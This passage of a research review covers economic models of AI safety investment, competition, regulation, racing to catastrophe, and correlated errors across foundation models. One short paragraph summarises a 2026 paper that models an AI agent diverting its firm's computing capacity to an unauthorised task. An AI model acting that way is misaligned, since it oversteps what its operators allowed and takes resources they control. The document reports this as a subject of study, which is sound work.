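Suppose the target is 5 instead of 30, and β = 1. The provider invests about 40 units, which gives every chatbot a safety level of √40 ≈ 6.3. With γ = 0.5, the combined benefit to consumers and companies, not counting harm to consumers from accidents, is highest at a safety level of about 7.4, which would require an investment of about 54 units. The companies' joint profit is highest at an investment of only 25 units. The provider therefore invests too little by the first measure but too much by the second.

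### How competition between firms affects safety

Tsoy finds that competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Fewer accidents mean lower costs, which let a firm take customers from its rivals. This is a gain for the firm but only a transfer within the industry. In the example with forty agencies and γ = 0.5, about 93% of the profit an agency gains by lowering its costs comes at the expense of other agencies.

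If the provider did no extra training and the agencies could agree on the safety level that maximised joint profit, they would choose about 8 instead of 30 (again with β = 1). A single company that owned the provider and all forty agencies would choose about 11, since it could share the provider's training among them. Such a merger would remove the collective-action problem, but in this example it would cut safety by almost two thirds from 30. The level that maximises the combined benefit to consumers and companies is about 27.

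More competitors can mean less safety in this model. With forty agencies, each has a small share of the market, so a lower accident rate saves it little. If only two agencies split the same total market, each one's target would be about 80 rather than 30. "Firms overinvest" here means only that they invest more than they would jointly choose, so it doesn't imply that a crowded market produces safer products than a market with two firms.

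These results depend on firms being similar and on AI changing their costs only modestly. Tsoy assumes that no firm can use the AI model to drive the others out of business. Tsoy also assumes that firms know how often accidents happen and what they cost. A small agency that doesn't know how often its chatbot invents refund rules can't calculate a safety target, and wouldn't know how much extra to pay for a safer model.

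### When a safety rule backfires

A regulator might set a minimum safety level for finished products. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that such a rule can make products less safe if it is weak and applies only to domain specialists, the downstream developers that adapt a model to a particular field.

They build on their earlier model of fine-tuning as a bargain. The provider and the specialist first agree how to split the product's revenue. The provider then brings the model to a safety level s₀, and the specialist raises it to s₁. Revenue grows with the final level, and each party's costs grow with the square of its own contribution:

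provider's profit = δrs₁ − c₀s₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rs₁ − c₁(s₁ − s₀)²

Here δ is the provider's share of the revenue, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the two parties' costs.

Let r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and let the parties split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25, so the final level is 0.50. Suppose the regulator then requires specialists to reach 0.49. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the provider now knows that the specialist must deliver 0.49 even if the provider does nothing. By contributing nothing, the provider saves its costs and still gets half the revenue. Its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, the final level drops to 0.49, and the specialist makes the entire contribution for almost no profit.

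A drop of 0.01 is trivial, but a lower floor can reduce safety by more. A provider that contributes nothing earns half the floor, so it earns more than its original 0.1875 whenever the floor is above 0.375. A floor of 0.38 therefore cuts the product's safety by nearly a quarter.

| Rule | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
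| Specialist must reach 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.50 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The revenue split in the table is fixed. Laufer and colleagues also analyse the 0.49 floor when the parties choose the split that maximises their total profit. The provider's share rises to about 88%, and safety again falls to 0.49. They prove that with these cost curves some floor backfires whenever both parties get part of the revenue, and find a wider range of harmful floors when the provider's share is larger.

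They then added performance as a second attribute and solved 49,686 games with different rules and revenue splits. Weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist still backfired. In another example with one provider and three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields. Adding a floor for the provider prevented this.

### Rules on both parties as a commitment

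In the last row of the table, the rules double the product's safety and both companies earn more. The companies could have agreed to those levels without a regulator, but the agreement wouldn't hold. Once the provider had raised the model's safety to 0.50, the specialist would earn 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75, compared with 0.25 for continuing to 1. The provider would then earn 0.125, less than it earned with no agreement. It can foresee this, so it doesn't make the larger investment.

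A rule that binds both parties removes the temptation. Laufer and colleagues describe such regulation as a commitment device and suggest that it may help explain why some companies ask to be regulated. They prove that when both parties share the revenue, a small increase in the safety level required of each can always leave both better off. This result depends on safety bringing in revenue. If customers can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one, r is close to zero and neither company gains much from the commitment.

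### Why the two models disagree about backfiring

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level for the agencies never reduces anyone's investment. If the agencies' target is 30, a minimum of 25 changes nothing, while with a minimum of 40 the provider still invests 100 and each agency adds another 10 units. If the target is 5 and the minimum is 8, the provider raises its investment from about 40 to 64, enough to meet the minimum for every agency.

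Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler cost curve and to their not directly modelling competition and bargaining. But their model does include bargaining, and its timing seems to matter more. In their model, the parties agree on the revenue split before anyone invests, so once a rule guarantees the final safety level, the provider gets the same revenue whether it did half the work or none. In Tsoy's model, the fee comes after the provider's training. A stricter rule then makes a safe model easier to sell, because each unit of safety that the agencies no longer have to supply themselves makes the model more valuable to them, and the provider can charge for part of that value.

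The two models also differ in how the downstream party responds when the provider cuts back on safety. In Tsoy's model, an agency aims for a total level of safety and makes up whatever the provider doesn't supply. In the other model, the specialist adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives, so without a rule any cut by the provider would lower final safety, and revenue with it. A weak floor protects the provider from that loss of revenue.

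A company that buys API access to a finished model at the current price is in a situation closer to the one Tsoy describes. A hospital chain that signs a revenue-sharing deal for a model the provider hasn't yet trained is closer to the one Laufer and colleagues describe. A regulator would therefore want to know which kinds of contract are common in an industry before setting a low minimum safety standard for its downstream developers.

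### Safety expectations and new providers

The need to trade performance for safety can also affect how many providers there are. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) assumes that the public and regulators watch a large, established provider more closely than a new one. The established provider must therefore sacrifice some performance for safety, for instance when its model refuses or hedges too often. A newcomer with fewer users can focus more on performance.

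One economic model of competition between an established company and a newcomer represents each company's foundation model as a linear regression. The training examples have two kinds of label, some giving the answer that is best for performance and others the answer that is best for safety. Each company chooses the mixture that maximises performance without exceeding the level of safety violations that would damage its reputation. The analysis then calculates how much data the newcomer needs to match the established company's performance.

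The answer is a finite amount, even if the established company has unlimited data. If the newcomer faces no safety constraint, it needs on the order of

N = (√L − √τ)^(−2/ν)

training examples. L measures how far the performance and safety objectives conflict, τ is the amount of safety violation the established company can get away with, and ν measures how quickly more data improve performance. With ν = 0.34, an estimate for language models, the formula is very sensitive to τ. Ignoring constant factors, a newcomer would need roughly 220 times as much data to match a company that uses a fifth of its labels for safety as to match one that uses half.

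If the established company has a large but finite dataset, the newcomer can keep up even if its own dataset grows more slowly. Over a middle range, the data the newcomer needs grows as the 0.75 power of the established company's data, so when the established company collects 16 times as much, the newcomer needs only 8 times as much. Beyond that range, more data barely helps the established company because its safety constraint limits its performance.

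A safety constraint on the newcomer makes entry harder again. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure the gap between the performance the two companies could reach with unlimited data. When that gap halves, the newcomer needs about eight times as much data, and eventually about fifteen times as much. If the public expected the same safety from both companies, the newcomer would entirely lose the advantage it gets from lower safety expectations.

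Strict expectations for large providers alone could thus make the market less concentrated, but customers would move to less safe models. Jagadeesan and colleagues call this a race to the bottom for safety. They assume that users choose purely on performance, but a bank that demands evidence of safety before buying would be harder for a careless newcomer to win over. They also leave out downstream developers, and don't ask whether the newcomer survives once it is large enough to attract the same scrutiny.

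### Would more providers make models safer?

*Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a Brookings working paper by Vipra and Korinek, argues that a concentrated market could reduce the pressure on providers to rush releases and skimp on safety research, but that it also weakens the pressure to satisfy customers. The paper recommends that regulators set quality and safety standards for the leading providers, much as they do for public utilities.

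Other papers argue more strongly that competition harms safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that it may lead AI laboratories to develop models faster than safeguards, and proposes that they cooperate on safety research. It notes that OpenAI's charter expresses concern about a race that leaves too little time for precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that competition is already causing a race to the bottom. Its evidence includes a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said that safety research should have a higher priority. The survey is good evidence that many experts want more safety research, but it doesn't show that competition is the cause of the shortfall, since a monopolist might also spend less on it than they would like.

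The argument that competition reduces safety spending assumes that providers pay for safety out of leftover profit. In Tsoy's model, they instead decide how much to invest based on how much more they could charge after one more unit of safety training. A price war that lowers all fees by the same amount reduces a provider's profit but not the return on that unit, so the provider keeps investing the same amount until it can no longer afford to stay in the market. A monopoly provider also has some incentive to invest in safety, because an agency will pay more for a model that reduces its accident costs, even if the agency has no other supplier.

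Tsoy sketches an extension to several providers in an appendix. After providers find customers, each customer firm can threaten to move to a competing provider. This threat lowers the firm's fee, but Tsoy says that investment in safety stays the same. The result requires some switching cost. With identical models and free switching, Bertrand competition would eliminate the providers' profits, and they would leave the market until only one remained.

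The conclusion that investment stays the same appears to overlook that m in the provider's formula counts its paying customers. If two providers serve twenty agencies each, each provider spreads its training over half as many customers and chooses (20 × 0.5 × 0.5)² = 25 instead of 100. The two providers together then spend less than one did, and each agency gets 5 units of benefit instead of 10.

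The appendix also covers agencies that use an open-weight model. It assumes the model has only baseline safety, so the agencies do all further training themselves. The table applies these cases to the forty agencies, again with β = 1.

| Supply | Each provider's investment | Total cost of reaching a target of 30 | Safety if the agencies' target is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 100 | 899 | 6.3 |
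| Two providers with twenty agencies each | 25 | 1,048 | 5.0 |
| Open-weight model with baseline safety only | none beyond the baseline | 1,160 | 5.0 |

The investment column is for a target of 30. Splitting the market makes the same safety more expensive for agencies with a high target, and for those with a low target it also makes the product less safe. This supports the claim that a few large providers can supply safety cheaply, though the size of the effect depends on assuming that two providers duplicate each other's work. If they shared their safety research, as some critics of rivalry propose, much of the extra cost would disappear.

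The model also assumes that provider and customer agree on what counts as safe. The case for competition is stronger when they disagree. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who gets advice from several AI models, each of which partly serves its provider's interests. One example is a doctor whose AI advisers give good medical advice on the whole but favour drugs made by their sponsors.

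Collina and colleagues require that some weighted combination of the providers' goals come close to the user's, though no single model has to be well aligned with the user. Mathematically, the user's goals must lie approximately within the convex hull of the providers' goals. For example, suppose each drug company sponsors one model, and each model gives its sponsor's drug the same undeserved bonus. Averaged across the models, every drug gets an equal bonus, so the ranking is the one the doctor wants.

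Under that condition, they prove that competition can serve the user almost as well as a perfectly aligned model would. In one version, the user tests all the models and picks the one that helps her most. Unlike a monopoly, a competing provider loses her to another if it pushes its sponsor's drug too hard, so in equilibrium the model she picks serves her well.

The condition can fail in a market with many providers. If one drug company has no model of its own, every adviser may undervalue its drug, and no weighting of their goals will correct that. Similar training data could also bias all the models in the same direction. Collina and colleagues tested the condition partly by rewording a prompt 100 times and having a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under each version. The best combination of versions matched the original prompt's ratings much better than any single version did.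 But the rewordings were all meant to give the same instructions, so many of their errors probably cancelled out, which may not happen with commercial providers' errors. In a more realistic test, the researchers compared language models' answers with people's answers in opinion polls, and combinations again did better than single models.

### Harm to third parties

In economic models of safety, companies invest in it because accidents cost them money or customers value it. A company has much less reason to prevent harm to someone who is neither its customer nor able to sue it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an AI system that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The price of the product doesn't reflect the harm to the victims. The report adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are spread over many people, appear late or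 are hard to trace to their source.

Competition for users can't correct this and may make it worse, because a provider that serves its users perfectly also serves the ones who want such images. The guarantee from Collina and colleagues concerns the user's goals, and the victim isn't a player in their game.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose AI agent diverts some of their computing capacity to an unauthorised task. The agent has some reason to limit the diversion if the firm's revenue pays for its computing. But if the diversion also harms other firms, investors may not account for all the costs, so governments might be able to improve welfare by curbing investment in AI.

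In another appendix, Tsoy adds harm to consumers and finds that counting it doesn't always raise the best level of safety investment. Safer models lower firms' costs, so firms sell more. If some harm remains however much anyone spends on training, higher sales expose more people to it. When training can remove most of the harm, the direct benefit outweighs this effect, and more investment is better.

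Making the provider liable for accidents may not increase investment in safety. Tsoy finds that if a regulator only moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it and nobody's investment changes. New liability for harm that no company previously paid for can raise investment, provided that training can prevent most of that harm, but it also makes the model less profitable, which tends to lower investment.

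### Catastrophic risk

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and considers only everyday errors that become steadily rarer with more data. For those errors, the number of providers mainly affects how much safety costs and who pays for it. A catastrophe caused by any one provider could harm every company and everyone else, so the number of providers matters for a different reason.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that race to develop AI more capable than the best human experts. The first to succeed has the best chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the prospects of all of them. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning, while its rivals bear most of the extra risk. It also leaves safety research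 less time to produce results before the most dangerous models arrive.

In the main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to complete the dangerous period, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. At the pace that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability would be 4.1%. If every laboratory instead had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, five times the assumed share, but did not slow down, the probability would fall only to 53.6%.

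Gan finds that adding laboratories generally strengthens each one's incentive to race. In the cases Gan calculates, total risk rises even when each laboratory responds by doing less research. This is the strongest theoretical support for concentration in this section. By the same logic, a single laboratory would have no rival to beat and would bear all the losses included in the model.

But the size of the effect comes mostly from the inputs. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Because Gan sets the strength of the contest so that laboratories choose the assumed racing speed, the model isn't evidence that they race that fast. In the model, laboratories would also slow to the coordinated pace without concentration if they all immediately published everything they learned about making models more capable, because none could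 get ahead. Gan notes that real releases come late and that laboratories keep some of their research private.

Rivals may also slow down without merging. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies when developers who share a catastrophic risk will hold back. The heads of several leading American AI companies endorsed the idea of holding back in September 2026. The threat that everyone will race later can give each developer a reason to go slowly now. Restraint is more likely when the danger is greater, when safety research advances faster and when developers care more about the future. But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can, so the same companies could end up either racing or holding back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on whether leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in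 the long run.

Even if the laboratories coordinated perfectly, they would not account for most of the damage a catastrophe could cause. The coordinated pace in Gan's model maximises the laboratories' own payoff and ignores everyone else's losses. A monopoly provider would ignore them too. It can lose at most what the company is worth, while the public could lose far more, so it may accept a risk that the public would refuse.

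## Theory and tests of shared failure

The economic models above describe how safe each product is, but not whether different products fail on the same cases. A customer misinformed by one chatbot can ask another, but this helps only if the second doesn't make the same mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term alludes to farming, where one disease can destroy a crop that every farmer has planted. They show that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock, and even if it is more accurate than what it replaced.

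### How a more accurate tool can make both firms worse off

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiter or a shared tool. The recruiters make their mistakes independently, while the tool gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

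A hypothetical example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter mistakenly ranks the best candidate last 40% of the time, leaving the other two in the right order. The tool makes the same mistake 20% of the time.

If both firms use recruiters, the best candidate goes unhired only when both recruiters overlook her, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. In that case the two hires are worth 2 in total. Otherwise they are worth 12, so the average is 10.4. If both firms use the tool, they share one ranking, which misses her 20% of the time, and the average drops to 10.0.

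Each firm still prefers the tool. The table gives a firm's average gain, depending on what the other firm does.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Its recruiter | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| The tool | 6.4 | 5.0 |

Each firm earns more by using the tool, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and earn 5.0 each instead of the 5.2 each would earn if neither used it. Their combined earnings would be highest, at 11.2, if only one firm used the tool, but the other would then switch too.

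A tool that overlooked the best candidate only 15% of the time would leave both firms better off even if they shared it. The harm occurs when the tool is accurate enough that each firm chooses to use it, but not accurate enough to make up for the lost second opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a range of accuracy exists under two conditions. The firm that hires second must do better with an independent ranking than with an equally accurate shared one, and it must benefit when the firm that hires first ranks less accurately.

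Some kinds of error don't meet these conditions. Suppose the recruiters and the tool each instead rank the weakest candidate first 40% of the time, with the others in the right order. If two firms share a ranking, the second avoids this mistake whenever the first does, and their hires are worth 11.2 on average. With separate rankings, the second firm can make the mistake even after the first has avoided it, and the average is about 10.7. Kleinberg and Raghavan also find that sharing makes no difference under the Plackett-Luce model, a standard model of noisy rankings.

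The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are mostly small. In one example with three candidates, the firms' joint result is about 4% lower with the shared tool. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 with the shared tool instead of 0.552. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite a later proof that if firms can freely choose their tools, the best possible joint result is at most twice what they achieve. That bound presumably requires that no hire loses money, because Kleinberg and Raghavan construct cases in which some candidates cost more than they produce and a shared tool turns a joint gain into a loss.

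### Who gains and who loses

With more firms, the effect on employers can be much larger. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which many firms compete for applicants, who have their own preferences among firms. One simulation has 1,000 applicants, 25 firms and 500 jobs. If each firm scores applicants independently, an applicant gets a job when the highest of her 25 scores is above the hiring cutoff. Strong applicants nearly always get at least one such score, so the firms together hire almost only the best people, even though each firm's scores are inaccurate. With a shared algorithm, each applicant has just one score, and an unlucky error keeps her from being hired anywhere.

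This result holds only if extreme errors are rare. Hedden and Raghavan note that Peng and Garg later proved the opposite for errors that are often very large. In that case, weak applicants are as likely as strong ones to get lucky scores, and hiring is no better than a lottery when there are enough firms.

Applicants do better on average under monoculture in this model, because anyone accepted by one firm is accepted by all of them and can take her favourite job. The number of people without a job stays at 500 because the number of jobs hasn't changed. Monoculture also reduces the advantage of people who can send many applications, since each extra application no longer gives them another chance of being accepted.

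Hedden and Raghavan answer the objection that monoculture locks people out by arguing that the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose three applicants compete for two jobs and the algorithms rank them at random. A given applicant misses out under 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and under 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, which is one third either way. Hedden and Raghavan concede that separate algorithms would get more people hired if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, but point out that this assumes more jobs.

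Correct answers from a chatbot aren't scarce in this way. If the travel agency's chatbot gives one customer the wrong refund rule, nobody else gets a right answer as a result. The same is true of a missed diagnosis. The argument therefore applies to jobs and university places, but in most questions of downstream safety, shared errors can increase the number of people whom every product fails.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a shared algorithm needn't discard second opinions, because it can combine many estimates into one. In their simulation of hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms did best when they all used the average of everyone's estimates, slightly worse when each used its own, and worse still when they all used one ordinary estimate. But somebody has to pay for all those estimates, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical. They add that human recruiters' errors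 aren't independent either, since many recruiters overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents.

### Can one supplier provide several independent models?

A supplier could try to avoid shared errors by training a separate model for each customer on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when this works. Some errors depend on random choices made in training, such as the model's starting point, and retraining with new random choices may correct them. Under certain conditions, the probability that all the models fail on a given case falls exponentially with the number of models.

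Other errors come from gaps in the data, and retraining on the same data can't fix them. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is well qualified but has an unusual career history. A random sample of 1,000 past applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody like her. In that case, the sample contains no evidence that such people do well, and every model trained on it may reject her. The supplier would need about 4,600 examples to cut that chance to 1%, and about 6,900 to cut it to 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid this need for more data.

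The proof assumes that the provider collects examples at random. Foundation models learn largely from what people have put online, so a provider that collects more of the same material may not fill a gap.

### Outcome homogenization

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, broaden the idea of monoculture to include systems that share components, such as training data or a foundation model. They also introduce the term outcome homogenization, which means that the same people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it as

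H = (share of people whom all systems fail) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

If three systems each fail 10% of people independently, all three fail 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of people, and H is 1. If all three actually fail 2% of people, H is 2% / 0.1% = 20. Dividing by the rate expected under independence lets researchers compare accurate and inaccurate systems.

To test the effect of sharing data, Bommasani and colleagues trained small models on records of German loans and US census responses. The census models predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. The researchers trained the models either all on the same people's records or on different people's records from the same dataset. Using the same records generally produced more homogenization, with a few exceptions. The models' error rates were almost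 identical either way, so a test of accuracy alone would not have shown the difference. In the census data, the effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a fairness audit that compares only groups could also miss it.

Sharing a foundation model did not consistently increase homogenization when Bommasani and colleagues adapted CLIP, an image model, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They compared linear probing, which leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its output; fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights; and training from scratch, which uses no foundation model. They expected probing to cause the most homogenization because it shares the most. But the models trained from scratch were the most homogeneous, followed by the probed models and then the fine-tuned ones. This may be because the models trained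 from scratch had seen only the celebrity photographs and had all learned the quirks of that dataset, while CLIP had learned from a much wider range of images.

Probing also caused the most homogenization in tests with RoBERTa, a language model. A third method, BitFit, changes less than 0.1% of the weights, but its results were about as homogeneous as those of full fine-tuning. The number of shared weights therefore doesn't reliably predict how much the errors overlap.

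Most companies that build on foundation models today probably resemble the probing case. An agency that writes only a system prompt changes none of the weights, and in Menlo's survey only 10% of AI developers trained a model further. However, the experiments used CLIP and RoBERTa, which are small and old by current standards, and measured overlapping errors rather than whether a particular safety fault survives fine-tuning.

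Products that share no known component can also fail the same people. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) analysed services that companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM sold between 2020 and 2022. They compared three services on each of eleven datasets of text, speech or faces. On one set of 2,000 spoken commands, the services had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings. Instead, all three failed on 12.9%, and these recordings made up more than half of the best service's errors.

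Improvements rarely helped the people whom every service failed. When Amazon reduced its errors on one set of Chinese reviews, it corrected 303 cases, all of which at least one rival had already got right. Across all the datasets, both rivals had also failed on 27% of the errors that an improving service could have corrected, but on only about 10% of those it did correct. A provider can thus report steady progress that does little for people with no working alternative.

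Human experts share errors too. Toups and colleagues compared image classifiers with dermatologists on photographs of skin disease and found that the dermatologists' results were even more homogeneous than the models'. The models agreed with one another more on darker skin, whether they were right or wrong, while the dermatologists' agreement didn't vary with skin tone. Replacing experts with models might therefore reduce shared failure overall but concentrate it among patients with darker skin.

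### Two systems that each err 10% of the time

Many companies hope to protect themselves by checking one model with another. How well this works depends on the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the systems err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. Suppose each system errs with probability p and the correlation is ρ. Then

probability that both err = p² + ρp(1 − p)

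share of the first system's errors that the second gets right = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)

With p = 10%, this gives:

| Correlation of errors | Both systems err | Share of the first system's errors that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If the errors of two systems have a correlation of 0.5, the second system catches half as many of the first's errors as an equally accurate, independent system would. Even then, someone has to notice that the systems disagree and work out which one is right.

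Two systems can both err without giving the same wrong answer. If one chatbot says a ticket is refundable for 30 days and another says 60, the agency can see that something is wrong even if the real limit is 14. If both say 30, comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error. If each system errs on 100 of 1,000 questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both err on 55. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the comparison misses 33 shared errors. Two independent systems would both err on 10 questions, and if each question had three equally likely wrong answers, they would choose the same one on only about 3.

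### Wrong answers that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 language models. On a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more answer options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

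These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, so they don't show how often both are wrong. Random choice is also a low baseline, because multiple-choice questions usually include at least one tempting wrong answer. Two models might both choose it without sharing any component.

Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict agreement. On the Stanford leaderboard, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Accuracy was a much stronger predictor. They estimate that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 points and sharing an architecture about 8. The errors of the two best models from rival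 providers may therefore overlap more than those of two average models from one provider.

Some pairs of models were almost identical. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, and they chose the same wrong answer in 99.87% of those cases. Kim and colleagues found no public statement that the two were related. A buyer who looks only at provider names could therefore miss a connection, or at least a similarity, between models.

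Shared errors also make models less reliable as judges. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It often overrated models from its own provider even more. An agency that has one model check another's answers could likewise miss the mistakes they share, and so record fewer errors than its customers encounter.

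They also tested the hiring theories on real résumés. In one simulation, up to 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants that their model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of those may have been unsuited to the job. When the firms competed to fill a fixed number of jobs, they hired worst if they all used the same model, but the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, as Peng and Garg had predicted. The firms hired best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

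The pattern extends beyond multiple-choice questions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than independent errors would explain. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. The paper also cites research showing that inputs attackers design to fool one model can fool others, depending on how much structure the models share. A second provider may therefore offer less protection against deliberate misuse than its separate name implies.

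### Shared blind spots or just hard questions?

Some questions are hard for every system, which makes errors correlate even if the systems have nothing in common. Suppose two systems always get the easiest 80% of questions right, and each independently gets half of the rest wrong. Each then errs on 10% of all questions, and both err on 5%. The correlation between their errors is 0.44, all of it due to difficulty.

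*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from both leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. Most of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. This result seriously challenges the claim that the models have too much in common.

But the method can also hide a real monoculture, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, it classifies the questions they miss as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the errors looked independent. A correlation between those models appeared as they added other companies' models to the data, because some of the added models could answer questions that all of OpenAI's missed.

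Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists on Hugging Face's leaderboard, where models formed clusters that matched their developers and model families better than their skills. For Stanford's leaderboard, they cannot tell whether the models are independent or all alike.

Toups and colleagues deliberately did not correct for difficulty, reasoning that what is hard depends on who is answering. They easily labelled the faces that all three emotion-recognition services got wrong. Calling a case hard doesn't help the person in the photograph if people find it easy and every product fails on it.

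The cause of shared failure hardly matters to an agency choosing a backup, since both systems fail together either way. It matters more to a regulator. If the models fail together because the questions are hard, breaking up a large provider wouldn't make the errors more independent. If they fail together because they learned from the same data, a provider with different data might help.

### Forecasts from three providers

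Forecasting questions can test whether models share errors without relying on wrong answers written by researchers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between their errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. All three tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen. The correlations were much the same after Spiro removed 154 questions whose outcomes may have been in some models' training data.

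Averaging helps little when errors are this similar. If k forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as good as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With k = 3 and ρ = 0.77, the mean of Spiro's three correlations, this comes to about 1.2. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth no more than 1/0.77 ≈ 1.3.

Part of the correlation comes from Spiro's definition of an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would be identical on every question. As with hard questions, a high correlation can reflect unpredictable events as well as shared bias. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research,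 not the same 568 questions.

Spiro also tested whether the models' biases had spread to people, using the 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Human forecasts on these questions moved towards what the models would later predict, but they also moved towards the truth. After Spiro allowed for that, the models' apparent influence was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

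This is weak evidence that no bias spread, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than any of the three models, so they had less reason than most people to copy the models. In another comparison, even before ChatGPT's release, the human forecasters were overconfident about many of the same topics as the models. That suggests the models learned some of their biases from people, though the comparison covers only five topics and the pattern could be due to chance.

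*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested the case of many users relying on one model by having ten copies of the same model trade on the answers to 50 questions. The average correlation between copies' errors was 0.68, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy, a difference within the margin of error. The correlation ranged from 0.59 for copies of Llama to 0.83 for copies of Mistral's model. This experiment recorded only right and wrong answers, while Spiro compared probabilities, so the two sets of figures don't imply that Spiro's rival models were more alike than copies of one model.

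### What predicts joint failure

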